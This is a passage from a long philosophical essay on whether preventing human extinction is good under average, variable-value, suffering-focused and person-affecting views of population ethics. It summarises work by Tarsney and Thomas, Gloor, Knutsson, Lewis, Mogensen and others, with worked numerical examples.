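Without a background population, future people would make up nearly everyone who ever lives. The average would be close to 2 whether there were 10¹⁵ of them or 10¹⁷, so extra people add almost nothing. With 10¹³ background lives, the value of survival is roughly proportional to the size of the background. The value grows in proportion to the number of future people, as it does on a critical-level view, only when the background far exceeds the future population.

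These figures measure importance, and they are positive because future people are assumed to be better off than the background population. If future people were worse off, a background population of the same size would make survival correspondingly bad.

### Does the result depend on counting animals?

Without animals, only a little of the importance remains. If we put 10¹¹ past humans with average welfare 0.5 into the same formula, the justified sacrifice is about 0.00003%. That is 16 times the figure with no background, but still tiny compared with the critical-level view's 20%.

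Other views count animals only partially. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that a mouse might count for a fiftieth of a person, which would leave a background of about 10¹⁶. Weighting mammals by lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex leaves about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population. Tarsney and Thomas think such weights conflict with giving everyone equal consideration, but their argument that the background is large doesn't depend on rejecting the weights.

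Counting animals can also change the sign of survival's value. Suppose that average welfare is 2 for past humans and −0.1 for past animals, and will be 1 for future people. Survival then lowers the average among humans but raises the average among humans and animals together, because past animals far outnumber past humans. Someone who counts past animals must also count future ones, but wild animals whose lives resemble those of past animals would barely change the average, because their welfare is already close to it. Factory-farmed animals with much worse lives would still count against survival.

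The average welfare of past animals is probably near zero, because most died young, and it may well be negative. If it is negative, Mogensen notes, the average view could favor human survival even if the resulting lives were, on average, not worth living. Many philosophers think implications like this refute the view. In Parfit's case "Hell Three", tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, and promise that any children these people have will suffer slightly less. On the average view, it is better to have the children.

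Non-philosophers are less consistent about such cases. When Mogensen and colleagues showed people concrete populations, they tended to approve of adding miserable lives if this raised the average. When asked about the same idea in the abstract, they leaned slightly against it, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale where 1 is very bad and 4 is neutral. The concrete answers give the average view some support, but people comparing two sets of numbers may simply be choosing the one with the better average.

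### Does the result depend on distant civilisations?

Humans could reach at most about 1% of the universe, so if life is common, at least about 99% of it is background, meaning that our choices cannot affect it. Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of other civilisations entirely speculative, and say that their average welfare could be anywhere from very low to very high. If they resemble our own future civilisation, then our future welfare will be close to the average, and our survival will make almost no difference on the average view.

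We have some reason to doubt that such civilisations are common. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁰ Earth-like planets in the observable universe, most of them older than Earth, yet we see no sign of life on any of them. One possible explanation is that complex animals are fairly common but technology is rare. The background would then consist mostly of animals, with average welfare near zero.

Distant civilisations can also determine whether survival is good or bad on the average view only if we are almost certain that they exist. Tarsney and Thomas's result about risky choices assumes that the background is certain to be large. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the background is only 10¹⁷ lives, and that survival would add another 10¹⁷ lives whose average welfare is higher by 1. Otherwise, the background is 10²⁵ lives, and the same number of descendants would have an average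 welfare that is lower by 5. Survival raises the overall average by 0.5 in the first case and lowers it by about 0.00000005 in the second, so the expected change is about +0.005. Someone who maximizes the expected average should therefore favor survival, despite being 99% sure that it would lower the average.

### Should lives we can't affect matter?

Many people find it absurd that the value of our future could depend on creatures that died millions of years ago. Beckstead imagined leaders who plan an asteroid defence for the sake of future generations and then learn that a large population with wonderful lives once existed in an unreachable region of the universe. It seems strange that this news should make the defence less important.

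Defenders of the average view could restrict the average to individuals in the decision-maker's causal future, the part of the universe that the decision could still affect. This restriction can change whether preventing extinction is good. Suppose that past individuals vastly outnumber present ones and have an average welfare of 1, present people average 5, and future people will average 3. Survival then raises the average over all time but lowers the average over present and future people. In an earlier version of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas describe the same reversal for any future whose average lies between those of the background population and the present generation.

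The restriction also makes people who share the view work against each other. Tarsney and Thomas give an example with two decision-makers, here called Ann and Bob. Ann first creates either a person at welfare 0, who will be dead when Bob decides, or a person at welfare −1, who will live later. Bob then creates either three people at welfare 5 or one at welfare 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that person and creates the one at 6, so the average from Ann's standpoint is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob creates the three at 5, and the average is 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives averages of 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Bob.

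This seems worse than letting the past matter, since the restriction makes the outcome worse by both people's standards even though they agree about ethics and know all the facts. The restriction may also fail to remove the large background population, because at least 10¹² wild mammals will probably live in the next century whatever we do about most risks. Mogensen adds that dependence on distant lives is very hard to avoid entirely, because it also arises in theories of how to choose under risk.

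A large background population creates another difficulty for the average view, which many find attractive because it avoids the repugnant conclusion. If average welfare in the background is zero, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given population of excellent lives. If the average is positive, adding people with bad lives can be better than adding a larger number of people with slightly good lives. Tarsney and Thomas find these implications nearly as counterintuitive as the ones the view was meant to avoid.

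Tarsney and Thomas also describe a way to exploit people who hold the average view. If the Andromeda galaxy were full of total utilitarians, they could create enormous numbers of creatures with welfare near zero and send us evidence of them. Averagists in the Milky Way would then have to act almost as if they held the total view. Tarsney and Thomas give this argument little weight, since almost any agent can be exploited in some way.

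### Variable-value views

On variable-value views, survival affects both average welfare and a multiplier that rises with population size but levels off. In the opening example, adding 100 people at welfare 1 lowers the average from 2 to 1.91. This is worse on the average view, but better on a variable-value view if the larger population raises the multiplier by more than about 5%.

If average welfare is negative, a larger multiplier makes the world worse. For example, if survival raised the average from −2 to −1.9 but also raised the multiplier by 10%, it would still be bad. Tarsney and Thomas show that whenever the average view favors survival, variable-value views do too, provided they give the resulting world a value of at least zero.

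When the background population is large enough, the multiplier hardly changes, so variable-value views also behave like a critical-level view with the level at a. Tarsney and Thomas can't give a general threshold for how large the background must be, because the multiplier may keep growing almost in proportion to population up to any size. Some variable-value views could therefore agree with the total view about every realistic future.

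### Digital minds with below-average lives

Suppose that survival leads to 10¹⁵ digital minds with welfare 1, and that only humans and digital minds count. If the 10¹¹ humans who have lived have an average welfare of 2, the digital minds lower the average to about 1.0001. This nearly halves the value of the world on the average view, even though the minds add 10¹⁵ units of welfare on the total view. Creating more of them does little further harm, because the average cannot fall below 1. If we also count 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates with average welfare 0, the same minds raise the average by about two millionths, so creating them is good on the average view.

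Dividing happy hours among very short-lived copies, such as Hanson's spurs, was disastrous at a critical level of 10, but it is an improvement against a large background with a slightly negative average. If a is −0.1, a million happy hours score about 114 when they belong to people who live for 80 years, and about 100,000 when each hour belongs to a separate spur. Almost all of the second score comes from the number of spurs, so a million spurs that felt nothing would score nearly as well.

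## Do negative and suffering-focused views favour extinction?

On the absolute negative view, happy lives add nothing to the value of the future, so human survival can be good only if it reduces suffering somewhere. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) uses this feature to make the best-known objection to the view. The philosopher Karl Popper had suggested that we aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so a ruler who cared only about minimizing suffering would have a duty to use the weapon, which Smart thought plainly wicked.

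Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and blowing up the world looks both intolerant and tyrannical. Smart replied that a sincere negative utilitarian would let the duty to reduce suffering override both principles. We resist even kindly tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and after the explosion there is no long run. (Popper later disowned the negative utilitarian reading of his remarks.)

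The conclusion doesn't follow as stated, because humans are not the only beings who suffer. Mogensen points out that killing all humans would minimize human suffering, but that we need a further argument to show it would minimize suffering overall. Smart came close to seeing this when he called the ruler a "world-exploder" and a saviour of the animals too. The objection would be much stronger if the weapon destroyed every being on Earth that can suffer.

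*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) describes several ways in which human extinction could increase suffering. A worse civilisation might take our place, wild animals would have more room, and nobody would be left who might one day help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again. But extinction would also stop humans from spreading suffering to other planets, and a new technological species might not evolve before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

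Knutsson also argues that the total view faces a similar objection. On that view, killing everyone and replacing them with beings whose total welfare would be slightly higher would be an improvement, even if the people killed had been living in a paradise without any suffering. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than Smart's case, because killing to prevent something terrible, as in war or euthanasia, usually seems less objectionable than killing to create extra happiness. This is a good reply to total utilitarians who use Smart's objection, but it doesn't answer people who think both killings are wrong whatever their consequences.

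Johan Gustafsson accepts that many familiar objections to negative utilitarianism also apply to classical utilitarianism, and has looked for new ones that apply only to the negative theory. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* contends that classical utilitarianism faces analogous and worse cases. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) instead revises the negative theory, and tries to avoid a duty to end all sentient life by basing value on needs rather than on pleasure and pain.

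### Space settlement

Smart's ruler wanted to spare living people future pain, such as toothache, but most suffering-focused writers today worry far more about what humanity might do beyond Earth. Suppose our descendants would end all wild-animal suffering on Earth, but would also have a one-in-100,000 chance of spreading wildlife to 100,000 planets like it. In expectation, they would create as much suffering as they ended.

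Lukas Gloor made the most detailed version of this argument in 2018. As far as we know, all present suffering is on one small planet, so the future could be vastly worse than the present. Without space settlement, humanity can hardly cause suffering on a cosmic scale. It could still fail to prevent such suffering elsewhere, but the universe looks empty, and only a compassionate civilisation with firm control of its future would be able to help. Gloor concludes that people who give priority to preventing suffering have more to lose from settlement than to gain. Preventing extinction from causes other than AI is therefore unpromising for them, and may be harmful. (Misaligned AI is an exception because it could settle space itself after killing everyone.)

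Catastrophes that nearly destroy humanity complicate the argument. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors, who would inherit domesticated crops and animals and already-mined metals. Gloor roughly estimates that 80–93% of such catastrophes would only delay space settlement. Gloor felt least knowledgeable about this part of the argument, and the estimate relies mostly on other researchers' opinions.

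Delaying settlement does little to reduce suffering, because galaxies last for billions of years. A civilisation that recovers after 10,000 years could still settle almost as much of the universe as one that never collapsed. Its values and institutions matter much more than the delay, and a collapse could make them worse, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz also warn. Preventing the catastrophe therefore increases expected future suffering by making settlement more likely, but it may also reduce suffering by making settlement go better.

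A simple model shows how these effects compare. Let q be the probability that the catastrophe only delays settlement, and let r be the suffering a rebuilt civilisation would cause in space, divided by the suffering our own would cause. Assume that settlement is certain if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and ignore any suffering that would occur without settlement. Preventing the catastrophe then reduces expected suffering if

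q × r > 1.

| Probability that the catastrophe only delays settlement | How much more suffering the rebuilt civilisation must cause for prevention to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 900% more |
| 50% | 100% more |
| 80% | 25% more |
| 90% | 11% more |
| 93% | 7.5% more |

On Gloor's estimates, preventing a nuclear or biological catastrophe is good even on the absolute negative view if the rebuilt civilisation would cause at least 7.5% to 25% more suffering than ours. Gloor thinks things would probably go worse the second time, but tentatively judges that the difference is too small to make up for the increased chance of settlement, and the result depends entirely on that judgment.

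Little evidence supports so fine a comparison. Memories of the collapse might make the survivors' descendants more careful with dangerous technology. With less fossil fuel, they would probably develop more slowly, which could distribute power more evenly or give their culture longer to mature. Slower development could also make them more conformist, which could be good or bad. Gloor acknowledges these uncertainties, which are too large for any confident claim about the sign. They do support the weaker claim that this is an unpromising way to reduce suffering, since one effect cancels much of the other.

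The sign is clearer for work that only helps survivors to rebuild. Suppose settlement after a collapse would cause 120 units of suffering. A refuge that raised the probability of recovery from 80% to 90% would add 12 units of expected suffering. On the total view, the same refuge is good if the rebuilt civilisation would have positive welfare overall. Gloor considers such work harmful on suffering-focused views if its only effect is to make recovery more likely. Real projects are harder to judge because they can have other effects. Stockpiling emergency food, for example, might mainly let survivors rebuild from less desperate conditions, which could leave them with better values.

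### How much more suffering must count

The model above counts only suffering. On a weak negative view, the sign depends on the break-even weight, which was about 16.5 in the earlier example with three futures. Gloor puts it much higher, at very roughly 100, when comparing extreme suffering with the best happiness that future technology could produce, and also mentions 1,000 to be cautious.

These figures depend on a forecast. Gloor guesses that a near-paradise is about 40 times less likely than a settled future with much less happiness. Suppose that one of 41 equally likely futures is a near-paradise, and the other 40 each contain one unit of extreme suffering and no happiness. The break-even weight is 100 only if the near-paradise contains 4,000 units of happiness. If it contains 400, the break-even weight is 10. A near-paradise could contain thousands of units, because a civilisation could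 devote most of its resources to happiness, while suffering might be a by-product of other projects. But someone who expects less happiness in the best futures should have a much lower break-even weight.

The ratios also have no agreed unit. Suppose one person thinks the worst suffering is ten times as intense as the greatest happiness, and gives each unit of suffering ten times as much moral weight as a unit of happiness. Another thinks the worst suffering is 100 times as intense, but gives units of suffering and happiness equal weight. Both would say that preventing the worst suffering is 100 times as important as creating the greatest happiness, but only the first gives suffering extra moral weight.

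Nobody has experienced the extremes of happiness and suffering that future technology might make possible, so introspection is a poor guide to how they compare. Many people feel that the worst human suffering is more intense than the best human happiness. That could be an accident of evolution that designed minds need not share, or it could reflect a real difference between happiness and suffering that no technology would remove.

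Surveys don't provide a stable number either. Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) found that people on average wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they considered a population better than none. In a pilot study about pushing a button to create a new world, the median answer was 100 to one. The answers changed surprisingly little with the intensity of the happiness and suffering. People required 72% of a population to be happy (about 2.6 to one) when extreme bliss was weighed against extreme suffering, and 82% (about 4.6 to one) when the happiness was only mild. Taken at face value, the 2.6 ratio is far below Gloor's threshold and would favor survival, but people who barely distinguish mild happiness from extreme bliss are probably not weighing amounts of happiness and suffering.

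### Can happiness make up for extreme suffering?

Some people reject ratios because they think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Magnus Vinding, author of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), defends this possibility in reply to MacAskill, who claims that any argument against creating a miserable life is also an argument for creating a flourishing one. Vinding answers that suffering is a problem for the person who suffers, whereas the absence of pleasure is a problem only if it deprives somebody, and an empty planet has nobody to deprive.

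MacAskill asks readers to picture happy children whose lives continue to go well, and to consider whether the world is better for their existence. Vinding thinks the example confuses the value of continuing a life with the value of creating one. The children already exist and want to go on living, so cutting their lives short would frustrate that desire, but it doesn't follow that creating them made the world better. Vinding also appeals to theories on which happiness is just freedom from craving and distress. If those theories are right, untroubled contentment is as good as intense pleasure, and no life is better than neutral.

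One can accept the procreation asymmetry without giving suffering any extra weight, so these points alone don't show that survival is bad. Vinding also argues that even a very successful interstellar civilisation might contain trillions of beings in constant agony, and doubts that any number of happy lives could make up for their suffering. On the total view, enough happy lives could. The total view implies that for any paradise, there is a better world that contains vast numbers of tortured people, as long as it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the "very repugnant conclusion".

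Even if suffering gets 100 times as much weight, 100 times as many barely good lives can still outweigh it. Only a lexical or threshold view rules this out. On such a view, the happiness of future people can't justify the extreme suffering that would come with it, so whether preventing extinction is good or bad depends on whether survival increases or reduces that suffering.

These stronger views also have serious problems. On the lexical version, one pinprick outweighs all the happiness in a paradise. A threshold avoids this but implies that suffering just above it matters incomparably more than suffering just below it. If the ban on trade-offs also covers risks, we should prefer a mediocre world to a near-perfect one with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single unbearable experience.

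People's own choices also seem to count against a ban on trade-offs. People go through childbirth, take dangerous jobs and drive for fun, all of which carry some risk of agony. Defenders of the ban reply that accepting a risk for oneself doesn't justify imposing it on others, and that people in comfort can't properly imagine what they are risking. Both replies have some force, but the opposite error is also possible, since people in agony may be just as unable to appreciate happiness.

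Mogensen writes that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, though many accept its central idea that suffering calls for a response in a way that a mere lack of pleasure does not. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* names several philosophers with negative or similar views, including Clark Wolf and Thomas Metzinger.

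### The case against raising extinction risk

If preventing extinction may be bad, it might seem that causing it would be good. Gloor and Knutsson both reject that step.

Part of their reasoning is about cooperation. Nearly everyone wants humanity to continue, and people who want to reduce suffering need allies to make the worst futures less likely. Trying to cause extinction would destroy their trust and discredit concern for suffering. Gloor adds that sabotage is a bad policy even among altruists who share the same values, because they may still disagree about how well the future will go, and neither side would gain if each tried to wreck the other's projects. Knutsson mentions a more speculative argument from decision theory, that a person's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do, so someone who chooses mass killing should expect more of them to commit atrocities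 too.

An attempt to cause extinction would also be likely to fail in a harmful way. Knutsson doubts that even a nuclear war would kill everyone. The condition q × r > 1 applies here as well. If a catastrophe has a 90% chance of leaving survivors who rebuild and settle space, causing it increases expected suffering whenever their civilisation would be more than 11% worse than ours, even without counting the suffering of the catastrophe itself. Nobody knows whether the rebuilt civilisation would be better or worse, so this consideration is weaker than the one about cooperation, but it still means we can't be confident that a catastrophe would reduce suffering.

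Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint, because someone who thinks suffering matters most could be mistaken, and extinction is irreversible. Some go further and argue that we should preserve humanity so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Gloor thinks this argument is overrated, because descendants who reflect carefully and act on their conclusions would probably avoid the worst futures anyway, and the greater danger is that such people never gain control. Still, Gloor gives the argument some weight, because later generations may discover considerations we have missed.

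None of this fully answers Smart, because the ruler's weapon is certain to work and would leave nobody to retaliate or rebuild. Someone who says the ruler must still not use it probably needs a moral principle that isn't only about outcomes. Gloor's position combines concern for suffering with such a principle, a duty to respect other people's life goals, and most people's goals require the world to go on.

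Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, approaches the question through the ethics of risk, without assuming any form of utilitarianism. Exposing people to severe harm is especially hard to justify when they haven't consented and someone else benefits. It is even harder to justify when the benefit is "pure", meaning that it doesn't relieve anything bad. For example, we may drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make a passenger's pleasure more intense.

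This reasoning counts against causing extinction, which would kill billions of people without their consent. Knutsson holds that we should treat involuntary extinction like any other mass death, with ten billion deaths worse than ten million because more people die. But the same reasoning restricts efforts to prevent extinction. If we secure a vast future for the sake of its happy inhabitants, we expose other future people to extreme suffering, and the victims in a bad future would mostly not be the people who would have flourished in a good one. Knutsson therefore favors measures against extinction, such as preventing major wars, that also reduce the risk of severe large-scale suffering or at least don't increase it.

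A critic could object that Knutsson's standard is too demanding. Knutsson treats a happy existence as a possible pure benefit, so the standard seems to count against having children who will probably be happy but might suffer terribly. Knutsson could reply that a child stands to gain from the life that carries the risk, whereas the victims of a cosmic catastrophe would suffer for other people's benefit.

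## Do person-affecting views care whether humanity survives?

Unlike negative views, which restrict the experiences that count, person-affecting views restrict whose lives count. Presentists and necessitarians think extinction is bad because of the deaths it causes, and that the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse. Some critics think the procreation asymmetry, by contrast, commits those who accept it to preferring extinction.

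### The deaths of people now alive

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Gregory Lewis, 2018) estimates what preventing extinction is worth if only the people it saves count. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone had died the next day, they would have lost about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of the risk. Each year, the project would cut the risk by one in a million and save about 247,000 life-years, at roughly $4,000 per life-year.

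Lewis entered uncertain inputs as ranges. On average, the project saved 330,000 life-years, or one for every $3,000, but the mean cost per life-year was $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is probably higher because it averages the cost per life-year itself, which becomes enormous whenever the project saves few life-years. Someone who maximizes expected value should use the $3,000 figure.

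Either figure supports Lewis's conclusion that preventing extinction compares well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries, but badly with the best global health charities. On Lewis's figures, saving a life by preventing extinction costs about $100,000 to $300,000. One commenter on the essay put the cost through the Against Malaria Foundation at $3,000 to $7,000 or more.

The same commenter reached a very different result by assuming a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that an extra $1 billion of safety research would remove a hundredth of that risk. Saving a life then costs $125. Both calculations value the same thing, so the roughly thousandfold gap comes from forecasts about how large the risk is and how much money can reduce it. Lewis thought the essay's forecasts were somewhat conservative. Another commenter pointed out that the same work would prevent disasters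 that kill hundreds of millions but not everyone. Such disasters are much more likely than extinction, and for a presentist they are nearly as bad per death.

Other replies questioned the value of the years saved, and one doubted that an average year of human life is good at all. Lewis answered that most people in almost every country surveyed call themselves happy, though the critic suspected that evolution has led us to overrate our lives. Some philosophers also think death is less bad for people who have only a weak psychological connection to their future selves. One commenter guessed that this might justify discounting future welfare by about 2% a year, which would reduce 32.5 years to about 24. Lewis thought such theories might justify a much larger reduction, by a factor of ten. Epicureans hold that death is not bad for the person who dies, so a painless extinction would not harm present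 people.

Presentists should also care less about extinction the later it would come, because people now alive will gradually die of other causes. Necessitarians can in principle object to a bomb with a thousand-year timer, because it would harm the people alive when it exploded, provided they would have existed anyway. But in practice, small changes in who meets whom, and when, alter which children people conceive. Any project large enough to affect extinction risk will eventually change the identity of nearly everyone born after it. Those people will exist under only one of the options, so a strict necessitarian can't count them.

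Both views could still give the far future great weight if people now alive might live to see it. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, appeal to a small chance of anti-ageing treatments or uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer. A 1% chance of 10,000 extra years would add 100 years to each person's expected lifespan and so quadruple the stakes in Lewis's estimate. (Nick Bostrom's 2026 model of when to develop advanced AI relies on a similar possibility.)

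### Do miserable lives count against survival?

Nils Holtug (2004) imagines that we can either continue the human race or let it die out by having no children, and would be equally happy either way. Among billions of descendants, a few would surely be miserable. On the asymmetry, their misery counts against creating them, while the happiness of the others counts for nothing. Holtug concludes that it would then be better to let humanity die out.

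In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) replies that this assumes a bad thing and a neutral thing always add up to a bad thing. The philosopher Johann Frick calls this assumption the decomposition principle. It would be true if "neutral" meant "worth exactly zero", but Broome's argument about adding a person at welfare 5 or 100 ruled out that reading. If the world with the extra happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the world without them, a neutral addition can cancel out something bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

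Mogensen shows this with small populations. The numbers in the table are lifetime welfare levels, and the order of people stays the same within each row.

| Nobody added | Outcome to judge | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 1 | Not worse than adding nobody |
| 5 | 5, −1, 5 | 5, 1, 1 | Not worse than adding nobody |
| 5 | 6, 1 | 5, 5 | Not better than adding nobody |

In the top row, "4, 4" is better than "5, 1", because the same two people exist, their total welfare is higher and they share it equally. "5, 1" is not worse than "5", because it only adds a happy person. So "4, 4" can't be worse than "5" either, even though the person who exists in both is one unit worse off and the only other change, adding a happy person, is supposed to be neutral.

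The middle row is a direct reply to Holtug. Adding two people at welfare levels −1 and 5 seems better than adding the same people at 1 and 1, since one gains more than the other loses. Adding them at 1 and 1 is not worse than adding nobody, so adding a miserable person together with a happy one is not worse than adding nobody either.

The same reasoning covers much larger populations. Suppose that survival would create a billion people at welfare 50 and a million at −50. This is better in total than giving them all a welfare of 1, which is not worse than extinction, so survival is not worse than extinction either. The reasoning fails if average welfare is negative, because giving the same people good lives would then always produce a higher total. It also requires that gains to the happy people can make up for the losses to the million. Someone who thinks that nothing can make up for extreme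 suffering will reject that step, and can accept both the asymmetry and Holtug's conclusion. Mogensen has shown that the asymmetry alone doesn't imply that conclusion.

Broome finds the decomposition principle compelling and concludes that adding happy people is not neutral. Several other philosophers, including Frick, would rather reject the principle.

### Neutrality can cancel the case for survival too

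The bottom row of the table works in the other direction. "5, 5" is better than "6, 1" but not better than "5", because it only adds a happy person to "5". So "6, 1" can't be better than "5", even though the existing person gains and the new person has a good life. Mogensen warns that the asymmetry may therefore make it hard to show that survival is good, even if we find other values in its favor and expect every future life to go well.

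Saving present lives could be one of the benefits that disappear. Suppose that extinction would leave ten present people with lifetime welfare of 30, while survival would give them 50 and add 1,000 future people at 25. Now consider a third outcome, in which all 1,010 people have a welfare of 30. It has more total welfare than survival, and shares it equally, so it is better than survival. But it differs from extinction only by adding happy people, so it is not better than extinction. Survival is therefore not better than extinction either, even though it saves ten people from an early death and harms nobody.

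Frick has since tried to avoid such results by making the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available. On this view, "5" is better than "4, 4" if those are the only options. Mogensen objects that outcomes can also come about by chance, without anyone choosing between them, and that it is hard to see why their ranking should differ in that case.

Greedy neutrality also permits large sacrifices. Steele (2022) observes that enough extra happy lives could offset an extreme deterioration in the lives of people now alive, so that the result is not worse overall. People often adopt the asymmetry to avoid the total view's demands on the present generation, but it protects that generation less than they might expect. Still, nobody has to make the sacrifice, because "not worse" is a weaker claim than "better".

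### From ranking outcomes to deciding what to do

Some philosophers treat the asymmetry as a claim about what we ought to do and leave open which outcomes are better. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, denies that we must ever create people just because they would be happy, but does not deny that there is some moral pressure to avoid extinction. Thomas (2019) gives the most fully worked-out theory of this kind in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. In that version of the asymmetry, we ought not to create people who would have bad lives, and we may, but need not, create people who would have good ones.

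Thomas begins with a simpler theory that does support Holtug. On the harm minimization view, an option harms a person by the most they could have gained under another option, counting non-existence as zero, and we should choose the option with the least total harm. If we can create Eve and Cain at welfare 10 and Abel at −1, doing so harms Abel by 1, while creating nobody causes no harm, so we must create nobody. The view extends naturally to risk by minimizing expected harm, but this would forbid having almost any child. Even a child who will have welfare −1 if a tossed coin lands on its edge, and 100 otherwise, faces some expected harm.

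Thomas rejects both verdicts and argues that they stand or fall together, using three principles for when two choices need the same answer:

- Personwise supervenience: each person has the same chance of each combination of welfare levels across the options.
- Statewise supervenience: in each possible state of the world, the same number of people face each combination of welfare levels, whoever they are.
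- Scale invariance: one choice is a copy of the other with every person's position multiplied by the same number.

"Supervenience" here means that the answer depends only on the facts listed. Thomas proves that, given all three principles, a theory's verdicts in choices without risk determine its verdicts in choices with risk. For example, anyone who maximizes total welfare when there is no risk must maximize expected total welfare when there is risk.

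Suppose we can create Ann, Bea and Cat, and there are three equally likely states. In each state, a different one has welfare −1 and the other two have 10. Each person faces a good gamble, with a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of −1. But every state contains two happy people and one miserable person, as with Eve, Cain and Abel. So if we may create one person whose life is a good gamble, we may also create a mixed population whose average welfare is good.

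This challenges the distinction, suggested earlier on Knutsson's behalf, between a child who stands to gain from a risky life and a victim who suffers for other people's benefit. If nobody can tell in advance who the victims will be, the two cases have the same structure. A critic could reject statewise supervenience, which Thomas offers only as a working hypothesis, but would then need a privileged way of naming people who don't yet exist, because the choice of names determines whether Abel is certain to suffer or three people share the risk of that suffering.

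### Hard and soft, narrow and wide

One of two questions Thomas leaves open is whether new happy lives can justify a cost to people who will exist anyway. Suppose Adam can either live alone at welfare 10 or live with Eve and Cain, with all three at welfare 9. On a "hard" version of the asymmetry, we must choose the world where Adam lives alone. On a "soft" version, either choice is permissible, because the happiness of Eve and Cain can justify Adam's loss but does not require it.

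Many theorists favor the hard verdict, but Thomas sees two problems with it. If creating happy lives can justify creating some miserable ones, it is puzzling that it can't also justify making Adam slightly worse off. The three principles also imply that anyone who accepts the hard verdict must prefer giving Eve a one-in-three chance of existing at welfare 10 to creating her for certain at welfare 9. In the published version of the paper (2022), Thomas argues that creating good lives can justify doing harm, and develops only two theories, which differ over the non-identity problem.

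That problem, which Parfit made famous, arises because policies with long-run effects usually change who is born. If we can create Eve at welfare 1 or a different person at welfare 10, choosing Eve harms nobody. On a "narrow" person-affecting view, either choice is permissible. On a "wide" view, we needn't create anyone, but if we do, we ought to create the better-off person. The wide verdict seems right when a couple chooses between two possible children, but Thomas notes that breeding a horse doesn't seem wrong merely because we could have created a human with higher welfare instead.

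It is also hard to explain why we should prefer one happy person to another if we have no reason to create either. *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron, 2023) offers a unified explanation that starts from the idea that we have moral reasons to prevent bad things but none to promote good ones.

Thomas's wide versions match up as many future people as possible across the two options and compare their average welfare. Suppose one policy leads to 100 future people at welfare 7 and another to 80 different people at welfare 8, and neither makes anyone else worse off.

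- On the total view we should choose the larger population, which has 700 units of welfare to the smaller one's 640.
- On a narrow version of the asymmetry either is permissible, because every life is good and nobody exists in both.
- On the wide, hard version we should choose the smaller population. Eighty people at 8 are better off than eighty at 7 by 80 units in total, and the other 20 people don't count because their lives are good.
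- On the wide, soft version either is permissible, because the 140 units of welfare in the 20 extra lives cancel the 80-unit reason against the larger population.

These verdicts can form a cycle when there are more than two options. Suppose the options are Adam alone at 100, Adam and two others all at 105, and Adam at 95 with the same two others at 125 each. On the narrow, hard version, we should prefer the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. No assignment of values to outcomes could produce that pattern, so the expected-value definition of a sign change doesn't directly apply. We can only ask whether an intervention is required, permissible or forbidden, given the alternatives.

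Thomas borrows a method from voting theory to choose among several options. An option is permissible unless a chain of reasons leads from it to another option and every chain back contains a link weaker than every link in the first chain. In this example, it is permissible for Adam to live alone at 100 or with the others at 95.

Thomas's method also solves a problem that the harm minimization view faces. Suppose that Adam can live alone with a welfare of 10, that Adam and Eve can both have 20, or that Adam can have −200 and Eve 100. Giving both of them 20 is better than either alternative when only those two options are available. But with all three available, it harms Eve by 80 units, because she could have had 100, so the harm minimization view favors having Adam live alone. Thomas's method selects 20 for both. Campbell and Kaczmarek, in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, argue that Thomas's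 theory and three others seem to solve this problem but face different ones that are just as severe.

### Preventing extinction or improving a drab future

Thomas applies the theory to a case in which the future will probably be great, with 10²⁰ flourishing people, but there are equally small chances of extinction and of a "drab" future with just as many people, whose lives are on average barely worth living. For the same sacrifice by the present generation, we can replace either the possible extinction or the possible drab future with a great one. On the total view, the two interventions are equally good, and both are better than doing nothing. Thomas assumes that the drab future would contain different people from the great one, and that the misery of its worst-off members outweighs our sacrifice.

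| Version of the asymmetry | Preventing extinction or doing nothing | Improving the drab future or doing nothing | All three options available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Either permissible | Must improve | Either intervention permissible |
| Wide, soft | Either permissible | Must improve | Either intervention permissible |
| Narrow, hard | Must do nothing | Must improve | Must improve |
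| Wide, hard | Must do nothing | Must improve | Must improve |

So every version requires the present generation to make a sacrifice for the long-term future, but none requires it to spend the money on preventing extinction. The narrow versions require the sacrifice only because the drab future contains some bad lives. If every life in it were slightly good, improving it would merely replace some happy people with happier ones. The narrow, soft version would then allow us to do nothing, and the narrow, hard version would require us to do nothing. The wide versions would still require us to improve the drab future. Thomas also mentions, but tentatively rejects, a different narrow, hard version, on which the good lives in the drab future make up for the bad ones and we must do nothing even in the original case.

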